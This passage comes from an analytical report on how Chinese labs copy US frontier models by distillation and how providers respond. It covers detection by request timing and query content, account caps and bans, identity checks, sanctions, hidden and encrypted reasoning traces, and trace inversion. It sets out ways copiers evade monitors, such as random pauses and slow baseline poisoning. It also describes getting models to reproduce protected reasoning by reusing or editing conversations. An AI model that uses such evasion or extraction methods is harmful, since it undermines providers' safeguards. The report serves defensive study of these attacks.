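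A copier's software usually runs a fixed number of workers. Each worker sends a request, waits for the answer, then sends another, often from a different account. With eight workers and 40 accounts, at most eight requests are in progress at any moment. When one account falls idle, another soon becomes busy, so the number of requests in progress stays much steadier than it would for 40 unrelated users.

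Khilar measures this with the ratio

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σᵢ Var(*X*ᵢ),

where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests that account *i* has in progress, *N* is the total for the group, and Var is the variance over time. *R* is 1 if the accounts are independent. If each worker is busy for a fraction *p* of the time and picks at random from *M* accounts, *R* is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*). With workers that are busy 80% of the time and 40 accounts, that comes to about 0.2.

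Timing is mainly useful for extending a list of known copiers. Khilar assumed that another detector had already identified a fifth of a campaign's accounts, then ranked the rest of the 742 accounts on a test server by how well their timing fitted that of the known accounts. When the campaign's software chose accounts at random, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one at least 92% of the time after 20 minutes of traffic. When the software used each account for a minute before switching, the figure fell to between 64% and 74%.

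A high figure of this kind is not enough to justify bans. In an earlier run with random choice, the figure was 94%, but 28% of the accounts at the top of the list were unrelated to the campaign. The method also perfectly picked out the accounts of a simulated legitimate company that split its work among ten accounts. Khilar acknowledges that timing can show that accounts share machinery but not why they share it.

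A provider can also test whether two accounts are linked by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers to one account by 0.15 seconds and checking whether the other account's next request arrives correspondingly late. Unrelated users have no reason to respond to the delays. But in a 36-minute test, random pauses of up to two seconds in the copier's software hid the effect. A copier can also avoid timing detection by giving each worker its own account, since the traffic then looks the same as legitimate automated jobs. This doesn't reduce throughput when quotas are loose, but it cut throughput to between 55% and 61% when quotas were tight and the copier could run few workers at once.

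### Comparing what groups of accounts ask

The subjects of the queries can also reveal a campaign. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries, from any number of accounts, with past honest traffic. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, with similar lists for queries on similar subjects. The detector then computes a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

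MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 · mean *k*(*x*, *y*).

Here *x* and *x*′ are different honest queries, *y* and *y*′ are different incoming ones, and *k* is a similarity score, close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant queries. If both batches contain the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.3 among honest queries, 0.5 among incoming queries and 0.2 between the two groups, the result is 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with one another, so it needs no examples of copying.

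In tests on 14 combinations of copying and honest traffic, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches. It caught every batch in which copiers sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% when they sent a tenth, and 59% when they sent a twentieth. Detection depends heavily on batch size. In a smaller set of tests with copiers sending a twentieth of the queries, the detector caught 74% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1% of batches of 100. The past traffic used as a reference also has to be free of copying. When 5% of the supposedly honest reference queries came from copiers, the false alarm rate rose to 63%.

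The detector performed worse on more varied traffic. Khilar ran a version of it on real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each IP address as an account. It caught 60% of simulated campaigns that used questions from a mathematics dataset and gave false alarms 11.6% of the time, against a target of 1%. One likely reason is that real users' interests change from week to week, whereas the legitimate queries in the original tests came from fixed datasets.

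Khilar's own detector looks for accounts whose mix of subjects differs from the usual one in the same direction, regardless of how far. Suppose one copying account asks only mathematics questions, and another hides them among an equal number of ordinary requests. The second differs from the usual mix only about half as much, but both lean towards mathematics. In 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the detector caught every campaign that used the mathematics dataset and 50% to 57% of those in which half the queries were padding. The false alarm rate was about 2%.

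Groups of honest users also change subject together, which limits any detector of this kind. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems. When Khilar simulated an honest customer testing a model on a public mathematics exam from ten accounts, the detector raised an alarm every time. The detector only identifies a coordinated change of subject, so a person still has to find out whether copying caused it.

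Copiers also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts the detector examined in the simulated campaigns, a far higher share than in real ones would be likely. When copiers were 2.5% or fewer of the accounts, none of Khilar's detectors both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target. A copier could also build up its traffic slowly, so that the provider's record of normal use came to include it. This cut the best detector's success rate from 98% to 32%.

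Content monitoring works better when the provider knows some of a campaign's accounts. Given 30% of them, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign, but this assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold.

A copier that disguises its questions may learn less from the answers. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that evaded every detector gave a small student model at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did. That student had only 360 million weights and was weak at mathematics. Students that already had the skill gained as much from disguised queries as from undisguised ones, and a Chinese lab with a strong base model is closer to their position.

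### Mixed traffic and bought transcripts

Proxy services weaken these signals by mixing distillation queries with other customers' requests. If a copier's queries make up a twentieth of a reseller's traffic, detecting them by testing the whole batch is as hard as it was for the MMD detector at that share. Linking the reseller's accounts doesn't solve this, because they share payment methods and infrastructure whether or not a request is for distillation. The provider can still ban the accounts for unauthorised resale, but it won't know how much of the traffic was copying or who it was for.

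Relayed requests are even harder to detect, because real customers wrote them. If relayed traffic matched honest traffic exactly, a detector that flagged 1% of honest groups would catch only 1% of relayed ones. Real relays may differ, for instance by mixing many people's conversations in one account or forwarding only difficult questions, but Khilar did not test this. Anthropic did find Moonshot's relay, which suggests that metadata can help identify relays even when their questions look like ordinary traffic.

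Bought transcripts leave even less to detect. Monitoring could at best identify the reseller that recorded them, not the company that trains on them.

### Sharing indicators and keeping users' data

Copiers divide their work among providers, so each company sees only part of a campaign. According to Anthropic, Z.AI had another US lab's top model solve security challenges, then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

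The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. These could include internet addresses, payment details or prompt templates. The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives developers common descriptions of the methods copiers use. *Distillation AI Systems*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports that the White House also planned to tell US companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate.

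Shared indicators help most if providers act on them quickly, since copiers replace their accounts within hours. They can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a company's payment details as a copier's, that company could lose access to several providers' models at once. Sharing the evidence behind an indicator would let other providers check it, but the evidence may contain customers' private data.

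Detection also gives providers a reason to keep and read more of what people write. Khilar's content monitor compares each week with the previous four and needs at least eight weeks of history to set its thresholds. Khilar warns that pooling everyone's queries can leak private information in new ways, and recommends human review before a provider acts on an alarm, which means that someone may read the conversations. When Anthropic investigated the relays, it found a request to analyse one person's movements through footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and another from engineers building a case system for Chinese police. The people who sent these requests thought they were using Kimi and DeepSeek.

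Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the content of their requests. This protects confidential work but leaves a content monitor with no past requests to compare. In a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists in countries where Claude isn't available had used a zero-retention service to hide what its users asked. A provider could store only the timing of requests. This is less intrusive, but Khilar points out that the time an answer takes also reveals something about its content.

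## Rate limits, identity checks and restricted access

A provider can limit copying without knowing who the copiers are by capping the number of requests each account may send per day. A copier who wants more data then has to open more accounts, which costs money. Identity checks, regional limits and bans raise that cost by making accounts harder to open or keep.

### What a cap costs the copier

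The amount of data a copier can collect is roughly

exchanges = accounts × daily cap × days each account survives,

counting every account the copier opens during the campaign. If an account costs *F* to open, each exchange carries an account cost of *F* / (daily cap × days). Halving the cap doubles this figure, and so does banning accounts twice as fast.

Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day came to roughly 860 per account. The table shows what the same traffic would cost under a daily cap of 100 exchanges per account, first alone and then with much faster bans. The $10 account price and the survival times are invented.

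| Requests per account per day | Days an account survives | Accounts in use | New accounts a day | Cost a day | Account cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 | 10 | 3,500 | 350 | $3,500 | 0.1 cents |
| 100 | 10 | 30,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 | 1 cent |
| 100 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | 10 cents |

The last row comes to about $110 million a year, which a company of Alibaba's size could pay. Getting enough accounts might be harder, since it would need 210,000 new ones a week, each with its own email address and means of payment.

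A cap of 100 would not stop many of the other campaigns. Xiaomi averaged about 13 requests per account per day, Moonshot's relay fewer than six, and the July campaign against OpenAI about two. No usable service could set its cap that low. Some accounts were probably much busier than average, but the copiers had enough accounts to stay under almost any limit.

The cap would restrict honest programmers sooner. If a coding agent needs a hundred exchanges to fix one bug, a cap of 100 allows one fix a day. Alibaba's 860 exchanges would cover only eight or nine, which a developer running several agents at once could finish in a morning. A company that has built Claude into its own product may send far more.

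Providers can give new accounts low limits and raise them as customers build up a payment history. The low limits restrict how much a new fake account can extract. But an API key stolen from an established company carries that company's higher limit, and the company may not notice the theft for some time. In a hacking case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen key for roughly three weeks.

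How much a cap slows a copier also depends on how much data the copier needs. The *s1* experiment used 1,000 reasoning traces, which ten accounts could collect in a day at 100 requests each. At the same rate, a thousand accounts could collect 800,000 samples, the number DeepSeek used to distil R1, in eight days. Those thousand accounts would need 100 days to collect 100,000 long programming tasks of a hundred exchanges each. Caps therefore work best against large-scale copying of agent skills, but they also do the most harm to paying customers who run agents.

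### Identity and payment checks

Fake accounts are cheapest when opening one takes only an email address and a card number. If the provider also requires an identity document and refuses to accept the same one twice, someone trying to copy the model needs a different person's document, or a different forgery, for each account.

OpenAI requires organisations to verify their identity before using some of its models. *We need to talk about org verification*, an angry post on the company's developer forum, calls the checks extremely invasive and lists ways around them. A copier could complete the checks itself, pay other people to do so, or use stolen accounts and keys. It could also search the web for publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, which requires no account.

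All of these methods would work to some extent, and Anthropic has reported the use of stolen keys. But the post's conclusion that verification achieves nothing is too strong. Paying a stand-in costs more than inventing a name, and a copier who needs thousands of stand-ins has to recruit and manage them. Public conversations are free, but the copier can't choose the questions.

Anthropic asks for proof of identity more selectively. It may require proof when its systems detect signs that an account is reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. This policy spares most customers an identity check, but it also misses copiers whose accounts look ordinary.

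Limiting how many accounts can share a payment card or device makes copying more expensive, because a copier needs more cards and devices. OpenAI began limiting paid accounts this way in early November 2026, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A copier can get around the card limit by generating a new virtual card number for each account, as Alibaba's first pool did. The limits can also affect families and small offices that share a computer or card.

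In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said copiers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. These programmes attract copiers because they typically offer cheaper or more generous access to people with little track record. Copiers now need stronger evidence that they belong to a university or company, but so do real students and two-person start-ups, which may have no registered office, company website or credit history.

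None of these checks cover an intermediary's customers, so a provider can verify a reseller without knowing who buys from the reseller. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required companies to get prior approval before reselling direct access to its models. Companies that only use the models inside their own applications are exempt. This gives OpenAI some control over legitimate resellers, but a proxy service that already uses false names has no reason to apply.

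Access through cloud companies leaves another kind of gap in these defences. When someone uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. According to CNAS, the cloud company can see who the customer is, while Anthropic may see little or nothing. Businesses value this privacy, and removing it would expose many confidential documents to find a few copiers.

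### Regional limits

If a provider refuses to serve China, anyone copying its model from there needs a foreign address and usually a foreign identity, both of which are easy to buy. Most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. CNAS found that software for running proxy services was unusually common in Singapore and Hong Kong. A provider could block the servers involved, but CNAS considers this impractical because ordinary businesses use the same infrastructure and operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a blocklist.

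Regional limits also send paying customers to the proxy services that copiers use, which helps keep those services in business. Many Chinese programmers and researchers want Claude or GPT for ordinary work and can't buy it directly, so they buy access from these services. The most popular seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales.

Opening sales to China would shrink this market, but it would also let the labs buy access more cheaply. Anthropic says it excludes China for national security reasons that go beyond distillation. A compromise would be to sell only to individuals and universities that prove their identity, though a lab could then recruit them to get access on its behalf.

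Access restrictions mostly shut out people who are not trying to copy the models. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of the rest could have had military uses, so Anthropic has a reason for caution. The finding also shows that scientists in these institutions want the models for the same purposes as scientists elsewhere, and that the regional ban had not kept them out.

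### Account bans

Bans shorten the time each account stays active. OpenAI's weekly bans, which number in the thousands to tens of thousands, rose sharply over the summer, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). This Japanese news report covers OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

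These totals are a poor measure of how much the bans hurt copiers. If copiers open 20,000 accounts a week and OpenAI closes as many, the number in use stays the same. The rise over the summer could mean that OpenAI was finding accounts faster or that copiers were opening more. The most useful figure would be the average number of exchanges an account completes before its ban, which neither company has published.

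Resellers treat bans as a normal expense. CNAS cites CloseAI, a Chinese proxy service that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists a "ban cost" among its operating costs. OpenAI and Anthropic try to ban linked accounts all at once, which is more disruptive because it stops the whole operation until replacements are ready. A copier can keep a second pool of accounts in reserve, as Alibaba did, but must then pay for idle accounts.

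Mistaken bans can harm customers. Yobelock, in *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, another post on OpenAI's forum, describes building a tool to rewrite marketing copy and testing its prompts with more than 100 automated cases on OpenAI's own evaluation platform. OpenAI then banned the account for distillation. More than two weeks later, support staff had either ignored the user's messages or replied that the email address didn't exist, although the ban notice had arrived at that address. The post gives only the user's side, but automated testing looks like small-scale copying, because both involve sending many similar prompts and saving the answers.

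On 8 November, many users complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts, often without emailing them. 机器之心 reports that these included accounts used for reselling, shared team accounts, student accounts and accounts registered in countries with lower prices, such as Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt. Some users said they had only used the free version to read academic papers, though people who broke the rules have a reason to deny it. OpenAI had not explained the bans when the article appeared, so any link to distillation is a guess.

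According to the same article, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. A delay that long can make someone miss a project deadline and cut them off from the saved conversations they need to finish the work elsewhere. Anthropic's false positive rate of below 0.1% applies to blocked requests, not banned accounts, and OpenAI's November post gives no rate.

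### Keeping a model from the public

The strictest limit is to keep a model off general sale. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not available to the general public. Since February it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs, all targeting models on general sale.

This fits the idea that restricted release works. A reseller can't open thousands of accounts for a model that has no public sign-up page. But there may be no attempts partly because few people have access, so their absence doesn't show that Mythos would be safe from a copier who stole an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects, and it might miss such a copier, whose requests could look like the customer's normal work. The labs may also have been satisfied with Claude Opus, which was easier to reach and already better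 than their own models at many tasks.

Restricting access to a model also shuts out legitimate users. Anthropic argues that this is sometimes necessary because a request filter can't always distinguish researchers with harmful intentions from those with legitimate ones. In one of its cases, a scientist was designing molecules from animal venoms to find new painkillers, using methods that could also produce paralysing agents. Anthropic concluded that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only through programmes for trusted users. Admission would depend partly on the applicant's institution, which would favour large universities and companies over independent researchers.

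Claude Fable, unlike Mythos, was open to anyone in a supported country, so only its safeguards could keep Z.AI from getting the cyber skills it wanted for its GLM-5.3 model. Anthropic says that Z.AI's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

This is unusually direct evidence that a safeguard changed a copier's plans, but it doesn't show that Z.AI ended up with a less capable model. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. The improvement could have come from Z.AI's own research, the other US models or both, but Z.AI's failure with Fable didn't prevent it. Guarding one model carefully gives a provider limited protection if its older models and its competitors' models are nearly as capable and have fewer safeguards.

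By contrast, a July test by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had significantly weaker cyber abilities than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on Fable data, and Fable's safeguards may have kept cyber skills out of that data. But the result doesn't fit easily with Anthropic's claim that general reasoning data also improves cyber skills, and K3 may have lagged for unrelated reasons, such as a weaker base model.

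### Government measures

In the White House memo of 23 April 2026, National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), the administration said it would share information with US companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The memo does not itself restrict anyone's access. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with their host governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing.

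Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, considers these steps reasonable but too weak, and compares them to two decades of ineffective American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren prefers tighter controls on chip exports, though these would hinder training a student model more than collecting the data.

In July, the administration began to distinguish more clearly between legitimate distillation, which Kratsios defended as vital to open innovation, and large-scale covert copying, which he condemned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for companies that engaged in such copying.

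Listing a company might not cut off its access to American models. Axios writes that it effectively would, unless the company obtained a licence. CNAS disagrees, because the Commerce Department does not currently treat answers sent through an API as a controlled export. CNAS thinks a listing would require US providers to screen their customers and would damage the listed company's reputation, but might not bar providers from answering the company's requests.

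CNAS recommends that the president declare a national emergency and prohibit Americans from providing AI services to named foreign companies. Full sanctions would apply first to proxy operators, then to the Chinese labs if they continued distilling. Anthropic already refuses to sell to these labs, so a ban on sales would change little by itself. Sanctions could do more, because they would also threaten the banks and payment companies that proxy services rely on.

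The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The bill would direct the government to identify and punish copiers. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim have also proposed sanctions. On 20 November, OpenAI was still calling for legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign copiers.

Customer identification rules could close part of the gap left by cloud companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The proposal covered rented computing power on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have applied to a company that only sells answers from its own model.

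Any such rule would also have to be enforced abroad, where many resellers operate. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. Customers had used the service to make fake sexual images. The defendants Microsoft named lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS wants the US government to seek help from the countries where proxies are concentrated, but warns that operators who lose one company can start again under another name.

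## Hiding the model's reasoning

Caps and bans limit how many responses a copier can collect. Providers can also put less information in each response, which they did first with token probabilities and then with reasoning traces.

### Token probabilities

A language model computes its token probabilities from a list of numbers called the hidden state, which condenses everything it has read so far. The hidden state might contain a few thousand numbers. The model's output layer turns them into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more:

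*z* = *W h*,

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* the weights of the output layer and *z* the logits.

The logits can't vary freely, because they are computed from a hidden state that contains fewer numbers. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and its output layer returns the first number, the second number and their sum. Three prompts might produce the logits (2, 1, 3), (4, 0, 4) and (1, 5, 6). An outsider would soon notice that the third logit is always the sum of the other two, which reveals the size of the hidden state and how the output layer relates the three tokens.

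Carlini and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They gathered the logits for many prompts into a matrix and found its rank, the number of independent directions in which the logits vary. The rank gives the size of the hidden state, and the directions give the output layer *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The APIs returned only a few probabilities at a time, but the researchers worked out the rest using a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. For less than $20, they recovered the complete output layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage.

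OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Recovering the output layer doesn't produce a working copy of the model, but the restrictions also hinder distillation. They leave a copier with fewer token probabilities for a student model to match, so the copier has to rely on sampled text.

The restriction makes the model less useful to other customers. For example, a company that uses a model to sort invoices might want a person to check any invoice whose most likely category has a probability of only 0.55. Without the probabilities, the company needs another way to find the uncertain cases.

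### From visible traces to encrypted ones

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning and showed users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning traces, as did Google with its early Gemini reasoning models and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the middle of 2025, Google and Anthropic had also switched to summaries.

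A summary can leave out nearly all the useful detail. In one example from *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), GPT-5 mini had to find a number *k* that makes two vectors parallel. The summary lists the planned steps, which are to compute both vectors, set up a proportion and solve it, but gives none of the results. The answer shows the algebra leading to *k* = −1/3, so the copier learns more mathematics from the answer than from the summary. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 mini's traces average about 3,200 tokens and its summaries about 690.

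The customer's program returns the encrypted copy of the trace with the next request, so the model can still use its full reasoning. Without that copy, a coding agent that had worked out the likely cause of a bug before opening a file might have to work it out again after reading the file. Anthropic calls these encrypted copies thinking blocks.

Encryption hides the reasoning trace from the customer, but the provider has to decrypt the trace so that the model can use it. Someone trying to copy the model can therefore get the trace without breaking the encryption if they can make the model repeat it.

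### How much exact traces add

In November 2026, OpenAI published an experiment on the value of exact traces. The teacher was an Astra-class model working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student, one on the reasoning summaries that users see and the other on the full traces. It then trained both with a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

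日本時事新聞 reports the students' scores on two cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browser components. The scores below are percentages. The students could reason for up to about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
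| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Students trained on full traces did better than those trained on summaries in all four comparisons. On SEC-bench Pro, however, reinforcement learning made much more difference than the type of trace. It raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, which left it 8 points behind the student trained on full traces. On ExploitBench, the gap grew from about 6 points to 10 after reinforcement learning, so further training doesn't reliably remove the advantage of full traces.

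The result also depended on how long the students could reason. When they were limited to about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, while the student trained on full traces scored 13.6%. The second student may have learned to reason at length and reached the limit before finishing, but this is a guess.

OpenAI concluded that protecting exact reasoning traces limits how much capability a copier can transfer. It also argued that a large set of full traces, even from permitted tasks, can teach skills that apply well beyond those tasks. OpenAI still needs to repeat the experiment with other student models and training procedures, as it plans to, before anyone can rely on the size of the effect.

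Javaheri and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. After reinforcement learning, their students had improved as much with easily obtained data as with full hidden traces. But the copiers in the two experiments had different advantages. Javaheri and colleagues warn that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough information to reconstruct approximate traces, whereas OpenAI's student learned from the summaries without any attempt to reconstruct the missing steps. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

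### How copiers reached the hidden text

OpenAI says the copiers it stopped in the summer of 2026 manipulated interactions with its models to make the models reproduce the protected reasoning. The copiers did not break its encryption, enter a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. The 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted over two days in July were attempts, so the copiers may have obtained far fewer reasoning traces.

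Encrypted reasoning from one conversation also worked in another, so a copier could carry it into a new session and get the model to write it out. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes a related problem. When users changed the earlier part of a conversation but kept the encrypted reasoning that followed, Claude could print that reasoning in readable form.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

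Both companies now check that encrypted reasoning comes back in the same conversation that produced it. One standard way is to compute a short fingerprint from all the preceding text and store it with the reasoning. When the reasoning comes back, the provider computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the stored one. The two will differ if even one character of the text has changed.

Suppose a tutoring program asks Claude for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5, and the pupil then asks a follow-up question. The program sends back the original question, the thinking block, the answer and the follow-up. Anthropic's version of the check, called preserved thinking, requires the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the earlier messages to be the same as when Claude produced the block. If the program has added an instruction before the original question,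 the API returns an error.

Developers can instead have mismatched blocks removed, so that Claude answers without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models automatically discard any reasoning that comes after a changed message. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict older or less capable models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, because a model with weaker safeguards might reveal that reasoning.

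Anthropic introduced preserved thinking in stages. It applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models. Anthropic started with new accounts on those models because it finds distillation most concentrated in them. Existing customers did not have to change their programs for those models, but a copier with an older account, or a key stolen from an established company, can still edit conversations on them.

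A separate check on Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 lets only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, use the block. If Anthropic bans a copier's account, the copier cannot move its saved conversations to a new account and try to extract the reasoning there. The check also protects customers who share a transcript without realising that its encrypted part contains private information.

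### Refusals and checks for leaks

Someone can also ask for the reasoning in an unaltered conversation. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, using past successful attacks as training data. It also trains them to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. A pupil who asks why the remainder is 1, for example, should still get an explanation, which the model can write without repeating its reasoning trace.

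Classifiers add two more checks, one for extraction attempts in the customer's input and one for leaked reasoning in the model's output. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that the output classifier also scans the values a model passes to a tool before they reach the customer's program. Otherwise, a model could leave its reasoning out of the answer and still reveal it in a tool call.

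A leak is hard to define, however. A check that only looked for wording shared with the trace would miss a translation. A classifier that judges meaning can catch translations, but a good explanation of the remainder question covers the same cycle of 2, 4, 3, 1 as the trace. The stricter the classifier, the more often it will block explanations that customers want.

### What the reported reductions measure

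OpenAI tested its defences against six AI models acting as attackers. The attackers had access only to what an outside user would see, and they adapted to the target's replies. The table shows their average success rate.

| Reasoning sought | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

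The success rate fell by a factor of 270 for earlier requests and about 25 for the current one. Tying reasoning to its conversation probably explains much of the difference, because it mainly protects reasoning from earlier in a conversation. The comparison can't show how much any one defence contributed, since the target model changed along with the defences. OpenAI has started adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so testing that model before and after the changes would be more informative.

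One attacker may have succeeded much more often than the average. If all six made the same number of attempts and five never succeeded, an average of 0.9% would mean the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time. A copier would use the method that worked best. Even at 0.9%, a million attempts would yield 9,000 traces, nine times the number used in the *s1* experiment. But making that many attempts without being banned would be difficult, and OpenAI's test didn't measure how often its other systems would have caught the attackers first.

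Anthropic reported on 12 October that reasoning extraction had fallen by 90 to 99 percent, based on real traffic instead of a staged test. According to 日本時事新聞, the figure covers only extraction on Anthropic's own infrastructure. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) calls the extraction "suspected". The measured amount would also fall if copiers moved to another company's models.

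A large percentage reduction in extracted traces can still leave a copier with plenty of data. If a campaign would otherwise have extracted ten million traces, a 99% cut would leave 100,000. A 90% cut would leave a million, more than the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

### Rebuilding the missing reasoning

Even if no reasoning trace ever leaked, copiers would still have the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, if available, the provider's summary, a method they call trace inversion. They trained it on the visible traces of an open reasoning model, then used it on a closed model's answers and trained a student model on the results. The rebuilt reasoning only has to be good enough for a student to learn from, even if it differs from the hidden trace.

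The first experiment used GPT-5 mini as the teacher and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights as the student. The student trained on rebuilt traces scored 77.6% on MATH-500 and 42.3% on JEEBench, a set of difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics questions. It scored 56.8% and 11.7% when trained only on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries.

These comparisons make the method look more powerful than it is, because training on answers and summaries made the student worse. A revised version of the paper reports that the same Qwen model scores 71.2% on MATH-500 and 28.3% on JEEBench without any fine-tuning. Training on rebuilt traces raised those scores by about 6 and 14 points, respectively.

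Some of that gain could also have come from the open model that supplied the example traces. The revised paper uses the newer GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher and allows a direct comparison. It tests two open models, DeepSeek's R1 and a much smaller model distilled from it. These are the Qwen student's scores, in per cent:

| Training data | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 |
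| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| The small open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 |
| Traces rebuilt with the small open model's help | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 |
| Traces rebuilt with R1's help | 76.0 | 43.7 |

With the small open model, GPT-5.4 mini's answers clearly helped, since the rebuilt traces beat the small model's own by 10 points on MATH-500 and 12 on JEEBench. With R1, the answers added 4 points on MATH-500 and nothing on JEEBench. A second student, based on Llama, did better on both tests with R1's own traces. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these subjects, so a copier who already had R1 had little to gain. Zhang and colleagues expect trace inversion to help most when the teacher is much stronger than any open model the copier can use. A lab trying to copy the best US models is in that situation, but these experiments did not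 include a frontier teacher.

Hiding the summary as well makes the method less effective, especially for a copier with weak tools. In another test, R1 served as the closed teacher and the small model supplied the example traces. The Qwen student scored 36.3% on JEEBench when the copier could see summaries and 29.7% when it could not, barely above the 28.3% it started with. With R1's true traces, the student scored 43.7%. But when R1 helped rebuild GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, removing the summaries lowered the student's score by only about 4 points on MATH-500 and 2 on JEEBench. Chinese labs have strong reasoning models of their own, so hiding summaries would probably do little to stop them.

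The method did not improve programming. The Qwen student scored 28.9% on LiveCodeBench before training and no higher after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues blame the style of the rebuilt reasoning, which resembles mathematical working and does not suit programming problems. *TraceForge* (2026) tries to reduce such mismatches by generating traces that resemble those of the student's own model family. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) proposes another way to distil reasoning without seeing the teacher's trace, so this weakness in programming may not last. For now, hiding traces may protect programming skills, the main target of recent campaigns, better than mathematical ones.

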